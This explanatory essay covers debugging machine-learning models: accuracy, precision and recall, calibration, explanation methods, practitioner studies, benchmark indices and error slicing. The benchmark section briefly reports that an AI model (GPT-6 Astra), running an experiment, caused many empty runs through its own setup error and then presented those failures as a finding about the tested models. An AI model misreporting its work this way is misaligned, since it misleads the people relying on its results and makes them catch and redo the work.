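# Explanations for debugging machine-learning models: whether performance is good enough, how the model works and why it made a mistake

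## Three questions about a model that goes wrong

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. To build one that detects pneumonia, a developer collects chest X-rays together with the right answer for each. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until its outputs match those answers as often as possible. The output for one X-ray ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia") is called a prediction, and a prediction that disagrees with the right answer is an error. Because a model can memorise its training examples, developers measure its performance on a test set of images kept out of training. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, state that this practice assumes the test set resembles the data the model will be used on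 elsewhere.

Debugging a model means finding out why it gives wrong answers and fixing the problem. According to the textbook chapter *Explainability*, this is by far the most common use of tools that explain models. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a wrong output by following the code step by step. If a line says "if the image carries a scanner tag, report pneumonia", the programmer can find it and delete it. A learned model can follow the same rule without any line stating it. One network that Zech and colleagues trained had 6,963,081 parameters, and reading through them would not reveal a rule about tags. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) calls it hardly possible for humans to debug behaviour that is stored in the weights. According to *Teaching Machine Learning in K-12 Computing Education* (2021), pupils learn to debug code by tracking each line, whereas training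 a model comes down to a trial-and-error search for settings and features that work.

Code can still be at fault. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study, one engineer described a change to the training code that swapped two variables. Training accuracy stayed high and nothing crashed. A colleague caught the mistake while reading the code, and the engineer knew of no other way the team would have found it.

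A failure is a visible gap between what a model does and what it should do, such as a wrong output, and a bug is the cause of a failure. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) places bugs in the data, in the program that does the learning or in the underlying software framework. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) had already argued that when programs come from data, faults in the data become bugs in the program. What the model has learned can also be a bug, so a developer may find two bugs behind one failure, such as an unbalanced training set and the bad rule the model learned from it.

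### An invented example

Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia classifier on 1,000 X-rays, and the classifier gets 900 right. A portable scanner, used for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, took 100 of the X-rays and printed a tag in the corner of each. The classifier gets 60 of these 100 right and 840 of the other 900.

The developer can ask whether the classifier performs well enough for its purpose, what logic it follows overall, and why it got a particular X-ray wrong. Interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) and *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) show that practitioners ask such questions.

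A model's performance is adequate if its measured performance is good enough for a stated use. The classifier's accuracy is 90 per cent overall, but 60 per cent on portable images and about 93 per cent on the rest. Portable images make up a tenth of the total and account for 40 of the 100 errors. A hospital might accept this classifier for sorting the queue of images, since a radiologist will read them all anyway. An intensive care unit, where most images are portable, should expect accuracy nearer 60 per cent, so the developer would hold back the release there. The developer would also want to know how many errors are missed cases and how many are false alarms, which the accuracy figures don't show.

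To answer the question about overall logic, the developer needs a global explanation, which describes the logic a model follows across many inputs. It can be a rule, or at least a list of the features that matter most. Here the rule might be "if there is a tag, pneumonia; if there is none, go by the lungs". That would fit the figures, because if 60 of the 100 portable patients had pneumonia, a model that labels every tagged image "pneumonia" would get exactly 60 right. The developer would then check the training data and perhaps find that nearly all the tagged images came from patients with pneumonia. The tag would be a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. The remedy is to crop the tags out of the training images, or add portable images of patients with healthy lungs, and train the model again.

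But the same 60 could have another explanation. Portable images may be less sharp, and the classifier may rely on the lungs in every image and do worse where they are hard to see. Cropping the tags would then not help. The same difficulty arises with real scanners. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 simple classifiers at successive depths of an existing chest X-ray model to see where in the network it became confident. For one disease, confidence rose early, the pattern they expected from the diffuse image noise of a particular make of scanner. But images from one of the two makes also had an "R" in the corner, and the researchers concluded that their curves could not show which kind of shortcut the model was using. The test set had only four positive cases from that make.

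A developer who wants to know why a model made a particular mistake can use a local explanation, which is an account of why the model gave one particular output. Suppose the classifier labels a portable X-ray of healthy lungs "pneumonia". The developer can paint over the tag and run the classifier again. If the output changes to "no pneumonia", the output for this image depended on the tag. Another error may involve an untagged image that is blurred because the patient moved. In a third case, the classifier may have been right and a clerk may have entered the wrong diagnosis. The repairs are, respectively, a second reading by a radiologist, a new scan and a corrected record. None requires the developer to know how the classifier treats the other 999 images.

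Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, match questions to kinds of answer in much the same way. For questions about performance, they list accuracy and similar scores, the uncertainty of each prediction, and a description of the model's strengths and limits. For questions about the model's general logic, they list rules, decision trees or the overall impact of each feature. For questions about a single prediction, they list the features that determined it, a rule the case satisfies, or similar cases with the same outcome.

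### Why one answer does not supply the others

*Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) notes that two models with the same performance can rely on different features. The invented classifier's performance can also change while its tag rule stays the same. If the only change were that all 100 portable images in the test set came from people with pneumonia, the rule would get all 100 right, and the total would rise from 900 to 940. The classifier would be no better, and the developer would lose the one figure that might have raised suspicion.

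Zech and colleagues tested something similar with real images. They drew training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospital systems, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent while varying how the cases were split between the two. They measured performance as AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). When both systems had equal rates, the model reached 0.739 on new images from those systems and 0.732 on images from a third system, in Indiana. When almost all the cases came from one system, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the original two but was 0.641 on the Indiana images. The higher score came from a worse rule that used an image's origin as a clue to the diagnosis. The Indiana images included only 39 pneumonia cases, so those estimates are rough, but the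 gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be chance.

The same study describes a real tag like the invented one. At one hospital, X-rays from the emergency department carried text that marked the use of a portable scanner, and a network could distinguish them perfectly from portable X-rays taken on the wards. Zech and colleagues warn that a pneumonia model could learn to treat portable scanning as a sign of disease, but they did not show that their own model had done so.

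A test score cannot reveal a bug that still lets the model give correct answers on the test data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that such bugs are common because the test set usually comes from the same collection as the training set and shares its accidental patterns. *Model Science* (2025) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photographs. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites earlier work in which a classifier used only the silent stretches of recordings to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from others with nearly 100 per cent accuracy. This proves that the recordings contain a giveaway, but the score cannot show whether a model given the speech as well would rely on it.

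Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, call this kind of hidden fault an "implicit failure". They built a bird classifier that recognised one species of duck by the presence of water, and used test photographs that also had water in them. The practitioners who examined the classifier did not think to look for faults behind correct answers until the researchers prompted them.

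Sound logic does not guarantee right answers either. A classifier that relies only on the lungs can still fail on a blurred image, because the evidence is not there. At the invented hospital, 60 of the 100 errors fall on images without a tag. Even if fixing the tag rule got every portable image right, the number of correct answers would rise only from 900 to 940, and those 60 errors would remain.

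### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Some models need no separate explanation of their logic. Liao and Varshney divide the field into directly interpretable models, such as small decision trees, rule lists and linear formulas, and opaque models such as neural networks, for which a developer computes an explanation after training (a post-hoc explanation). The chapter *Explainability* gives an example of a directly interpretable model, a scorecard that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It adds up points for five factors concerning age and earlier arrests, anyone can check it by hand, and its accuracy is similar to that of commercial tools. The whole card is the global explanation, and the sum for one person is the local explanation. The card does not show whether age ought to count or whether its predictions are accurate enough to use in court.

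A readable model is harder to build for X-rays, because the inputs are pixels and a short rule about pixels rarely works well. Developers then use post-hoc methods, most of which only approximate how the model works. For example, they can train a simple model to imitate the opaque one and read the imitation instead. *Explainability* points out that the imitation may use a person's sex where the original never did, even if the two models' predictions match closely. *GFGE* (2026) bases the choice between a readable model and post-hoc methods on the question, the available evidence and the consequences of error. That seems right, and it means that no single method is best for all debugging.

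An explanation's faithfulness is how far it reflects what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach their goal, and warns that an unfaithful explanation can hide the ways a model fails. For example, a radiologist would be persuaded by a heat map that highlights the lungs in a tagged X-ray. But if the tag determines the model's output, the map is unfaithful, and a developer who trusts it is worse off than one who had no map.

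Heat maps of this kind display attributions, which are scores for how much each part of something contributed to an output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes attributions to the features of the input (the pixels of the tag), to the training examples (the tagged X-rays the classifier learned from), and to the components inside the model.

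A component can respond to text printed on an image without causing the model's errors. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined the 144 attention heads of an image model, components that each give some patches of an image more weight than others. One head favoured the corner with the printed text over the lungs in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. They then switched off that head in a classifier for chest diseases. Only 10 of the 200 predictions changed, and they changed about as often for images where the head had favoured the corner as for the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other components carry the same signal, so tests of the output cannot detect it. The result fits equally well with a classifier whose diagnoses never depended on the text, especially because they first located the head in a model trained on general photographs rather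 than X-rays. Comparing the classifier's diagnoses before and after painting over the text would help to distinguish the two explanations.

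## What developers ask: interviews and observation

Early AI researchers who built knowledge-based systems sorted explanations by the question a user might ask. In 2009 Lim and Dey applied the idea to context-aware software, which adapts to its user's situation, for instance by silencing a phone during a meeting. They crowdsourced questions about scenarios with such software and grouped the questions into types. Liao and colleagues list the types as input, output, why, how, why not, what else, what if, certainty and control.

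Liao and colleagues adapted the scheme to machine learning as a "question bank". They surveyed the methods for explaining models and identified which question each method could answer. Four of Lim and Dey's types (how, why, why not and what if) applied unchanged. The researchers derived two more from the methods, "how to be that" and "how to still be this", and added input, output and performance, for a total of nine categories. The right-hand column of the table matches these categories to the three questions a developer asks when debugging.

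| Category | What the person wants to know | Question in debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How good the predictions are | Is performance good enough? |
| How | What logic the model follows overall | How does the model work? |
| Why | Why this case got this prediction | Why this mistake? |
| Why not | Why this case did not get a different prediction | Why this mistake? |
| What if | What the model would predict if the case were different | Mostly "why this mistake?" |
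| How to be that | What change would give the case a different prediction | Mostly "why this mistake?" |
| How to still be this | How far the case can change and keep its prediction | Mostly "why this mistake?" |
| Input | What data the model learned from | None of the three |
| Output | What the output covers and how to use it | None of the three |

The researchers then interviewed 20 people who worked on the design of AI products at IBM, nearly all of them on different products. Each picked one product and listed the questions its users asked. The interviewer then went through the categories on cards, with "why" and "why not" on one card and the three hypothetical categories on another. Those who had time left ranked the cards by priority.

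The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Another 22 were specific to one product, such as a request for the summary of an article. The remaining 24 showed gaps in the question bank. For example, users asked how the system would change over time and what other people had experienced with it.

Informants often ranked the "why" card first. Why questions came up for every product, usually after an output that surprised the user. Informants repeatedly ranked performance last, especially for users with no background in AI and for less critical decisions. They doubted that lay users could interpret an accuracy figure, and some worried that accuracy on test data would not match what users experienced. They still wanted to help users answer questions of adequacy, which begin "Is the performance good enough for...". One informant pointed out that doctors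 tolerate many false alarms because a missed tumour can change a life. The low ranking is therefore a reason not to show users a bare score, but only a weak reason not to measure performance.

It is also a poor guide to what developers need. The informants were mostly designers, all at one company, and they were speaking for users such as doctors and supply-chain managers. A developer deciding whether to release a model can hardly put performance last. The informants said that "how" matters more to people who check a model's quality or can adjust it. They also said that "what if" resembles the way data scientists debug, although only three of the 170 user questions were what-if questions. An informant who worked with text models did raise one complaint that applies directly to developers, which was that highlighting the keywords behind a prediction would not explain an error and could make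 it more puzzling.

### Developers and a faulty bird classifier

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed developers for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. According to Balayn and colleagues, the only explanation method these developers mentioned was saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. The developers used them to understand wrong predictions and identify spurious features.

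To find out what else developers might want, Balayn and colleagues held 18 interviews with practitioners. They described an imaginary model that classifies scenes in photographs and showed examples of its right and wrong predictions. Then they asked how the practitioner would decide whether the model was ready for use and, if it was not, how they would find out what was wrong with it. Practitioners typically looked at one image, guessed which feature the model was relying on, and tested the guess on more images. In this way they built a global explanation from local ones. None used the automatic debugging methods that researchers have published.

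From these interviews and the literature, the researchers derived nine functions for a debugging tool:

- performance, overall and for each class
- browsing the data
- local explanations
- global explanations
- comparing explanations across images or classes
- ranking explanations by importance
- "what if" tests
- searching for particular explanations
- expert knowledge of what the model ought to rely on

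The practitioners asked for only some of these. They never mentioned searching, for instance, and only a few talked about altering an image to see what the model would do.

The researchers built a tool with all nine functions and watched 18 practitioners use it for an hour each. Six had little or no experience with image models, five had some and seven had more than four years. The task was to take over a classifier for ten bird species from an intern who had left and decide whether the company could release it.

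The researchers had planted faults in the model through their choice of training photographs. Every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no other training photograph did, so the model learned to identify the bird by the cactus. It failed on test photographs of the bird without a cactus, and it was right on those with one only because the cactus was there. The monk parakeet was the only green bird in the training set, and the model recognised it by its colour alone. For the pine grosbeak, the researchers used photographs of the red males, so the model confused the yellow females with American goldfinches.

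Participants received one point for finding a bug and proposing a suitable repair, and half a point for describing the bug well without a suitable repair. The average score was 3.5, and the best of the experienced participants scored seven. Five participants proposed changing the set of classes, for example by splitting the pine grosbeak class into male and female classes.

These scores do not measure only what participants found unaided, because the researchers raised four particular failures with them after they had explored freely. The plots of the results leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs and had not wanted to look for bugs by examining the model's features. If the average also leaves them out, it makes the tool look more effective than it was. The study also had no comparison group that saw only the photographs and the performance figures. The researchers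 point out that people in the earlier interviews mostly skipped checking their guesses and proposed less precise repairs, but those people were discussing an imaginary model.

The sessions are most informative about how people worked. They usually started from the confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true species and a column for each predicted one, with correct predictions on the diagonal. Clicking on a cell brought up its photographs, with saliency maps and a list of features such as "cactus" or "red". The researchers had made these lists by paying crowd workers to name what the saliency maps highlighted, then calculating how strongly each feature was associated with each predicted species.

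Some participants formed a guess from a few saliency maps and checked it against the list. Others started from a suspicious feature in the list and checked it on a few photographs. The two kinds of explanation revealed partly different faults, with lists better for frequent features and saliency maps better for rare failures. For example, the list showed that the model used red to recognise pine grosbeaks. But participants had to look at the one American goldfinch that the model had mistaken for a pine grosbeak to see that the brightness of the picture had given the bird a red feature. Only two participants could explain another rare failure, a single lesser goldfinch classified as a hairy woodpecker. The others said they had no similar mistakes to compare it with.

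This way of working does not fit the common assumption that a person's role determines which explanations they need. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, a conceptual framework that includes no new interviews, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) recommend global methods for developers and auditors, who care about a model's general behaviour, and local methods for people who use its outputs or are affected by them. In the bird sessions, most of the participants with long experience of image models relied mainly on saliency maps for individual photographs, because this was the method they knew best. Less experienced participants moved more easily between local and global explanations. Earlier work with tabular data had found, by contrast, that people with more expertise in explanations used more kinds of them. Familiarity with a method may matter more here than a person's job.

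Participants seldom thought of hidden faults until someone prompted them, partly because the confusion matrix draws attention to wrong predictions. Some found one by accident when they compared misclassified photographs with correctly classified ones and noticed that the maps for the correct ones highlighted the background. Others read through the global list and stopped at "water" or "branch", which should not identify a bird.

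Several participants made wrong diagnoses. Some assumed that whatever the map highlighted in a correctly classified photograph was proper evidence, so they blamed whatever was different in a misclassified one. Applied to the woodpecker, this reasoning would have led them to accept the cactus as proper evidence. Others settled on a cause after seeing very few photographs and proposed repairs that would not have worked. One decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species, found pictures that seemed to support this, and stopped looking. The global lists also misled people when an interesting feature occurred in hardly any photographs.

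Only two participants asked how the tool computed the saliency maps, and only four questioned whether the lists were faithful to the model. Balayn and colleagues connect this with data scientists' misuse of explanations, which Kaur and colleagues described in 2020. Yet participants gave every part of the tool an average usefulness rating of at least four out of seven. Researchers can learn from interviews and ratings what people want and are used to, but not whether an explanation is correct. Balayn and colleagues could recognise the wrong diagnoses only because they had planted the faults themselves.

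### A catalogue of 112 questions

A much longer list than the question bank appeared in 2025. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, set out 112 questions that people might ask while building and using a model:

| Subject | Number of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 21 | Are some populations under-represented? |
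| Setting up the analysis | 11 | Why does this measure of performance suit the problem? |
| Training process | 19 | Did any errors occur during training? |
| Model output | 17 | Which features influenced this prediction? |
| Model quality | 17 | Do the errors fall into groups with similar characteristics? |
| Diagnosis and advice | 27 | How can the developer correct mislabelled data? |

Only the 34 questions about output and quality clearly fall under the three debugging questions. The catalogue also shows how much a question can vary with who asks it. A specialist in the field where the model will be used may ask whether the model is good, while a data scientist may ask whether it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time.

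Paterakis and colleagues compared the list with the features of 23 programs, 14 for explaining or monitoring models and nine for building them automatically. Even when they scored each type of software by its best program on each subject, it answered only a small share of the questions. Open-source explanation programs concentrated on model output and often covered little about data, training or quality. None of the 23 offered automated guidance on diagnosing problems in the data, the model or the training process, so users had to inspect the results and work out the cause themselves.

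This is evidence of a gap in the software, but its size depends on which questions are on the list. Paterakis and colleagues drew their list from the literature, existing products and their own experience, and have not tested it with users. They expect an AI agent, which they have proposed but not built, to answer the 27 questions about diagnosis and advice, so existing programs were bound to do badly on those. Three of the five researchers work for JADBio, whose product is among the 23. The list also covers only models that learn from labelled examples, mostly tables and images.

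### Developers of language-model applications

People who build applications on language models often use a model that another company trained and steer it with a prompt, which is a set of written instructions sent with each request. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) interviewed five practitioners in Korea about how their teams find, diagnose and deal with failures. The applications included banking chatbots, summaries of call-centre conversations and a tool that turns questions in everyday language into database queries.

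The practitioners described an endless cycle in which colleagues, testers or early users reported cases that nobody had anticipated, and the developer usually added a rule to the prompt and quickly checked whether the change generalised. Most preferred this to fine-tuning (training the model further on their own examples) because it was faster and cheaper. One had spent two months adjusting prompts. Accuracy rose, but the team eventually "just had to settle".

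This is again a question of whether performance is good enough, and a single accuracy figure would not answer it. Practitioners often found the model capable enough but had difficulty getting it to follow a particular organisation's policies. For example, some clients did not want a chatbot to mention competitors' products. Teams tested for such things, as well as for irrelevant questions and requests at several levels of difficulty, but they often put their test sets together informally. Without a written statement of what the application should do, it can be hard to say whether an output is a mistake.

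A developer can go through this cycle without an explanation of the model's logic. If a chatbot names a competitor, a new rule may stop it, whatever caused the behaviour. But the rule may suppress only the reported case and leave similar ones unchanged, which is why the quick check matters. Lee and Kahng built a tool to make that check more systematic. With this tool, the user, rather than the tool, explains the mistake by marking an output as wrong and writing a short reason. The tool then generates similar cases for the user to label. These go into a growing test set, on which the user compares the old prompt with the new one. In a trial with 16 people, users of the tool wrote more detailed instructions and built larger test sets than users of a baseline tool.

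Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but they suggest that developers may try a fix before looking for the cause when changing a prompt takes seconds. A developer who has to collect new photographs and retrain an image classifier has more reason to get the diagnosis right first.

### Whether three questions are enough

Some researchers use only two categories of explanation. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of studies with people, divides explanations into global and local, and counts a model's accuracy as a global explanation because it describes the model as a whole. But a developer needs to distinguish how accurate a model is from how it works, as the chest X-ray experiments by Zech and colleagues showed.

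The case for having more than three questions is stronger than the case for having fewer. "Why not" seems to be a separate question, since informants in the IBM interviews complained that existing methods answered "why" but not "why not". Liao and colleagues point out that a method often has no information about which other outcome the person has in mind. In debugging, however, the developer usually knows the right answer. The question "Why did the model call this female grosbeak a goldfinch?" already implies "and not a grosbeak", so a good explanation of a mistake has to address both.

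"What if" is better understood as a way to test an answer than as a separate question. A developer can remove the cactus from one photograph to see why the model classified it as it did, or from all of them to see what the model relies on in general. Ma groups such tests with local explanations because people usually want them after seeing a particular prediction.

Local and global explanations are less distinct than the threefold division implies. Balayn and colleagues treat them as the ends of a scale, because practitioners often worked somewhere in between. In the bird sessions, practitioners preferred explanations of how the model distinguished two species. However, a feature that separates two species may matter little across all ten, and only one participant noticed this problem. Developers should therefore say which cases an explanation covers, as "global" or "local" may not be precise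 enough.

Questions about data do not fit under any of the three questions, which concern what the model does. "Are there cacti in all the woodpecker photographs?" is about the training set, and a developer could answer it before training any model, but developers often arrive at it through the model. Four participants in the bird sessions used the explanations to explore the data, searching for a feature to see how the photographs represented it. Questions like these concern where the bug came from. Developers need to ask both kinds, since a developer who knows that the model relies on cacti may still not know which photographs to add.

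The cause may also lie outside the model and its data. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analyses 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models. It attributes the main reliability problems to the software environment, configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. People may be more likely to report a program that will not run than a wrong answer, so the figures are probably a poor measure of how often such models make mistakes. But for such failures, explaining the model's logic would be wasted effort, and the developer should check the installation and settings first.

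## Is performance good enough? Measurement and error analysis

The invented pneumonia classifier gets 900 of 1,000 X-rays right. If 160 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right 840 times. The classifier's 90 per cent accuracy is therefore an improvement on 84 per cent, and whether that is enough depends on how the hospital wants to use the output.

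### Two kinds of error

For a yes-or-no question, a confusion matrix has four cells: cases found, cases missed, false alarms and healthy patients correctly cleared. The classifier's results could break down like this:

| Images | Found | Missed | False alarms | Cleared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable (100) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Other (900) | 70 | 30 | 30 | 770 | 70% | 70% |
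| All (1,000) | 130 | 30 | 70 | 770 | 65% | 81% |

Precision is the share of "pneumonia" outputs that are right, and recall is the share of pneumonia cases that the classifier finds. Recall on portable images is perfect because the classifier labels all 100 of them "pneumonia". A developer who looked only at recall would conclude that the classifier handles portable images best.

If the hospital uses the classifier to decide which images a radiologist reads first, a false alarm only moves a healthy patient up the queue. If the hospital instead sends patients home whenever the classifier outputs "no pneumonia", the 30 missed cases matter far more than the 70 false alarms.

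Most classifiers produce a number between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the output becomes "pneumonia". Suppose a lower threshold reduces the missed cases from 30 to 10 but raises the false alarms from 70 to 170. Accuracy falls to 82 per cent, which is worse than that of the program that always outputs "no pneumonia". But if a missed case costs the hospital ten times as much as a false alarm, the total cost falls from 370 units to 270, compared with 1,600 for that program.

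The same costs determine the best threshold, if the classifier's output is a true probability. For a patient with probability p of pneumonia, answering "no" has an expected cost of 10p and answering "yes" has an expected cost of 1 − p. These are equal when p is 1/11, so the classifier should report pneumonia whenever the probability is above about 9 per cent.

This calculation can go wrong if the classifier is poorly calibrated. To check calibration, a developer groups images by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share of its patients who are ill. Predictions and outcomes can match overall but differ within a slice, a subset of the data whose members share a describable property. For example, if the classifier gave all 200 images that it flags a 65 per cent probability of illness, that figure would be correct for the 200 together, but too high for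 the portable images, where 60 per cent of patients are ill, and too low for the others, where 70 per cent are.

Precision also depends on how common the disease is, so a model that passes its evaluation can fail in use where the disease is rarer. The classifier raises a false alarm for 70 of 840 healthy patients, or about 8 per cent. Suppose it kept this rate and its recall in a screening programme where one person in 100 has pneumonia. Among 1,000 people, it would find about 8 of the 10 cases and raise more than 80 false alarms, so precision would fall from 65 per cent to 9 per cent.

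### How certain the figures are

A different 1,000 X-rays would have given a slightly different score. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. If a developer drew many test sets from the same population and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

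For the whole test set, the interval runs from 88.1 to 91.9 per cent. If the hospital requires 90 per cent, the test result is too imprecise to show whether the classifier meets the requirement. For the portable slice, which has only 100 images, the interval runs from about 50 to 70 per cent. Although this interval is wide, an intensive care unit that requires 80 per cent can reject the classifier. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many portable images.

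The interval for recall, about 75 to 87 per cent, is wider than the one for overall accuracy because only 160 patients in the test set have pneumonia. The formula is also unreliable when the measured proportion is close to 0 or 100 per cent. The classifier found all 60 cases in the portable images, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though a classifier that misses one case in 20 would find all 60 about 5 per cent of the time.

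These intervals account only for the uncertainty from random sampling. They assume that the images are independent, which is false if one patient contributes several, and that the images come from the population on which the hospital will use the classifier. Intervals calculated from the first two hospital systems could not have predicted how much worse Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model would perform at the third.

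### A benchmark index and an employer's standard

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because developers often choose between them by their scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly equal scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

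None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. Whether an output is good enough can therefore depend on its purpose.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), an account of an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that a model's score is the share of items on a grading list that its output satisfies, and that only 100 per cent means Epoch could safely hand over the task. A score of 65 per cent does not mean that the model can do 65 per cent of the job, because the items it satisfies may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text allowance, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone at Epoch would have had to notice the mistake and redo the work.

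The researchers had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. This success rate is presumably high enough for charts because a bad one is easy to spot, unlike a badly designed experiment.

The index can also hide differences that matter for a particular use. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A team choosing a coding model by overall score would pick the one that scores lower on coding, although gaps this small may not mean much. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a different overall score, 166.

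In the earlier round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65 per cent on Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.2 then reached 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and its score on the tasks also rose. GPT-6.2 Astra also rose on the index but still averaged 65 per cent on the tasks. The comparison is rough, since Epoch may have changed the tasks between rounds. The first round had only 11 tasks, so the result on a single task could move a simple average by as much as nine points. A gap of 17 points is probably real for this kind of work, but it is little evidence about other work, such as customer service.

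### From one mistake to a slice

If performance is not good enough, the developer needs to know where it falls short. Reading individual errors can suggest where to look, but one error may not reveal a wider problem. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, point out that developers usually treat a single mistake as a bug in ordinary software but not in a model. In their example, a developer notices that a classifier for toxic comments has flagged a few harmless remarks about Muslims. To find out whether this is a general fault or a coincidence, the developer needs to measure the classifier's error rate on more comments about Muslims.

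Error trees help when the data come with recorded properties. Microsoft's open-source Error Analysis tool, for example, trains a small decision tree to predict whether the model will get a case wrong. For the X-rays, training would try properties such as scanner, age and ward, choose the split that best separates errors from correct answers, and repeat the search within each branch. The first split would probably separate portable images from the rest.

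Each branch shows its error rate and its share of all the errors, and the developer needs both. The portable branch has an error rate of 40 per cent, against less than 7 per cent in the other branch, but the other branch contains 60 of the 100 errors. A branch with two images and one error would have the highest rate, but fixing it would remove only one error. An error tree can split the data only on properties that someone has recorded. If the hospital kept no record of the scanner, the tree might split on the ward instead, because wards differ in how often they use portable scanners.

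Behavioural test suites check for specific behaviours that a model should have. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 for language software, has three types of test. The first uses simple cases with known answers, such as "I did not like the food" for a program that judges whether a review is positive. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one person's name with another. A directional test makes a change that should push the output in one direction. For example, adding "The service was terrible" should not make the program rate a review as more positive. For the X-ray classifier, painting over the scanner tag would be an invariance test. The developer could run it on images without a diagnosis, because it only checks whether the output changes.

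A suite like this can expose a fault that no test score would reveal, but only if someone thought to write a test for it. A failed test also does not show how often the fault matters in use, because the developer chose the examples.

To measure how often a suspected problem occurs, a developer has to find real examples that match the suspicion. Yang and colleagues looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing evaluation results, and found 17 criteria that people used to divide data into subsets, or slices. Sixteen relied on existing labels or simple programs, such as one that measures text length. Developers often suspect problems that such programs cannot detect, such as "translations that are overly literal". Ribeiro and colleagues wrote 41 tests for three language tasks, and Yang and colleagues judged 32 of them hard to turn into slices with a simple program.

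SemSlicer is a tool that makes slices from a written description. The user supplies a dataset and a criterion, which can be a single word such as "Muslim". A language model turns this into a yes-or-no question, and either the model or the user can refine the wording. The tool can then add a few labelled examples, generating some if the dataset has too few. Finally, a language model, which can be smaller and cheaper, answers the question for every text. SemSlicer found remarks about Saudi Arabia and the Turkish ruling party that a keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" misses.

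Here a language model decides which texts are "about Muslims", though it is debatable whether a complaint about the Turkish ruling party counts. Yang and colleagues argue that a moderately accurate slice can still be useful, and the invented figures support this. If a fifth of the images in a "portable" slice did not belong there, its error rate would appear as about 33 per cent instead of 40, still five times the rate elsewhere. This holds only if the slicing mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's own. If the slicing model puts confusing texts in the slice because they are confusing, the slice will look worse than it is.

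### Automatic slice discovery

All these methods need a recorded property or a suspicion about where the model fails. Slice discovery algorithms search for groups of errors without either. They convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and then look for clusters.

Domino (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) uses embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give a picture and a matching description similar embeddings. It clusters examples by their embeddings, their correct labels and the predictions of the model being debugged, so examples in a cluster tend to share the same kind of mistake. Domino then retrieves the phrases whose embeddings best match each cluster, such as "a bird on water".

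PlaneSpot (Plumb et al., 2022) compresses the classifier's internal representation of each image to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and clusters the images. It does not describe the clusters, so the developer has to look at the images in each one and work out what they have in common. Johnson et al. (2023) found that people can misread such groups.

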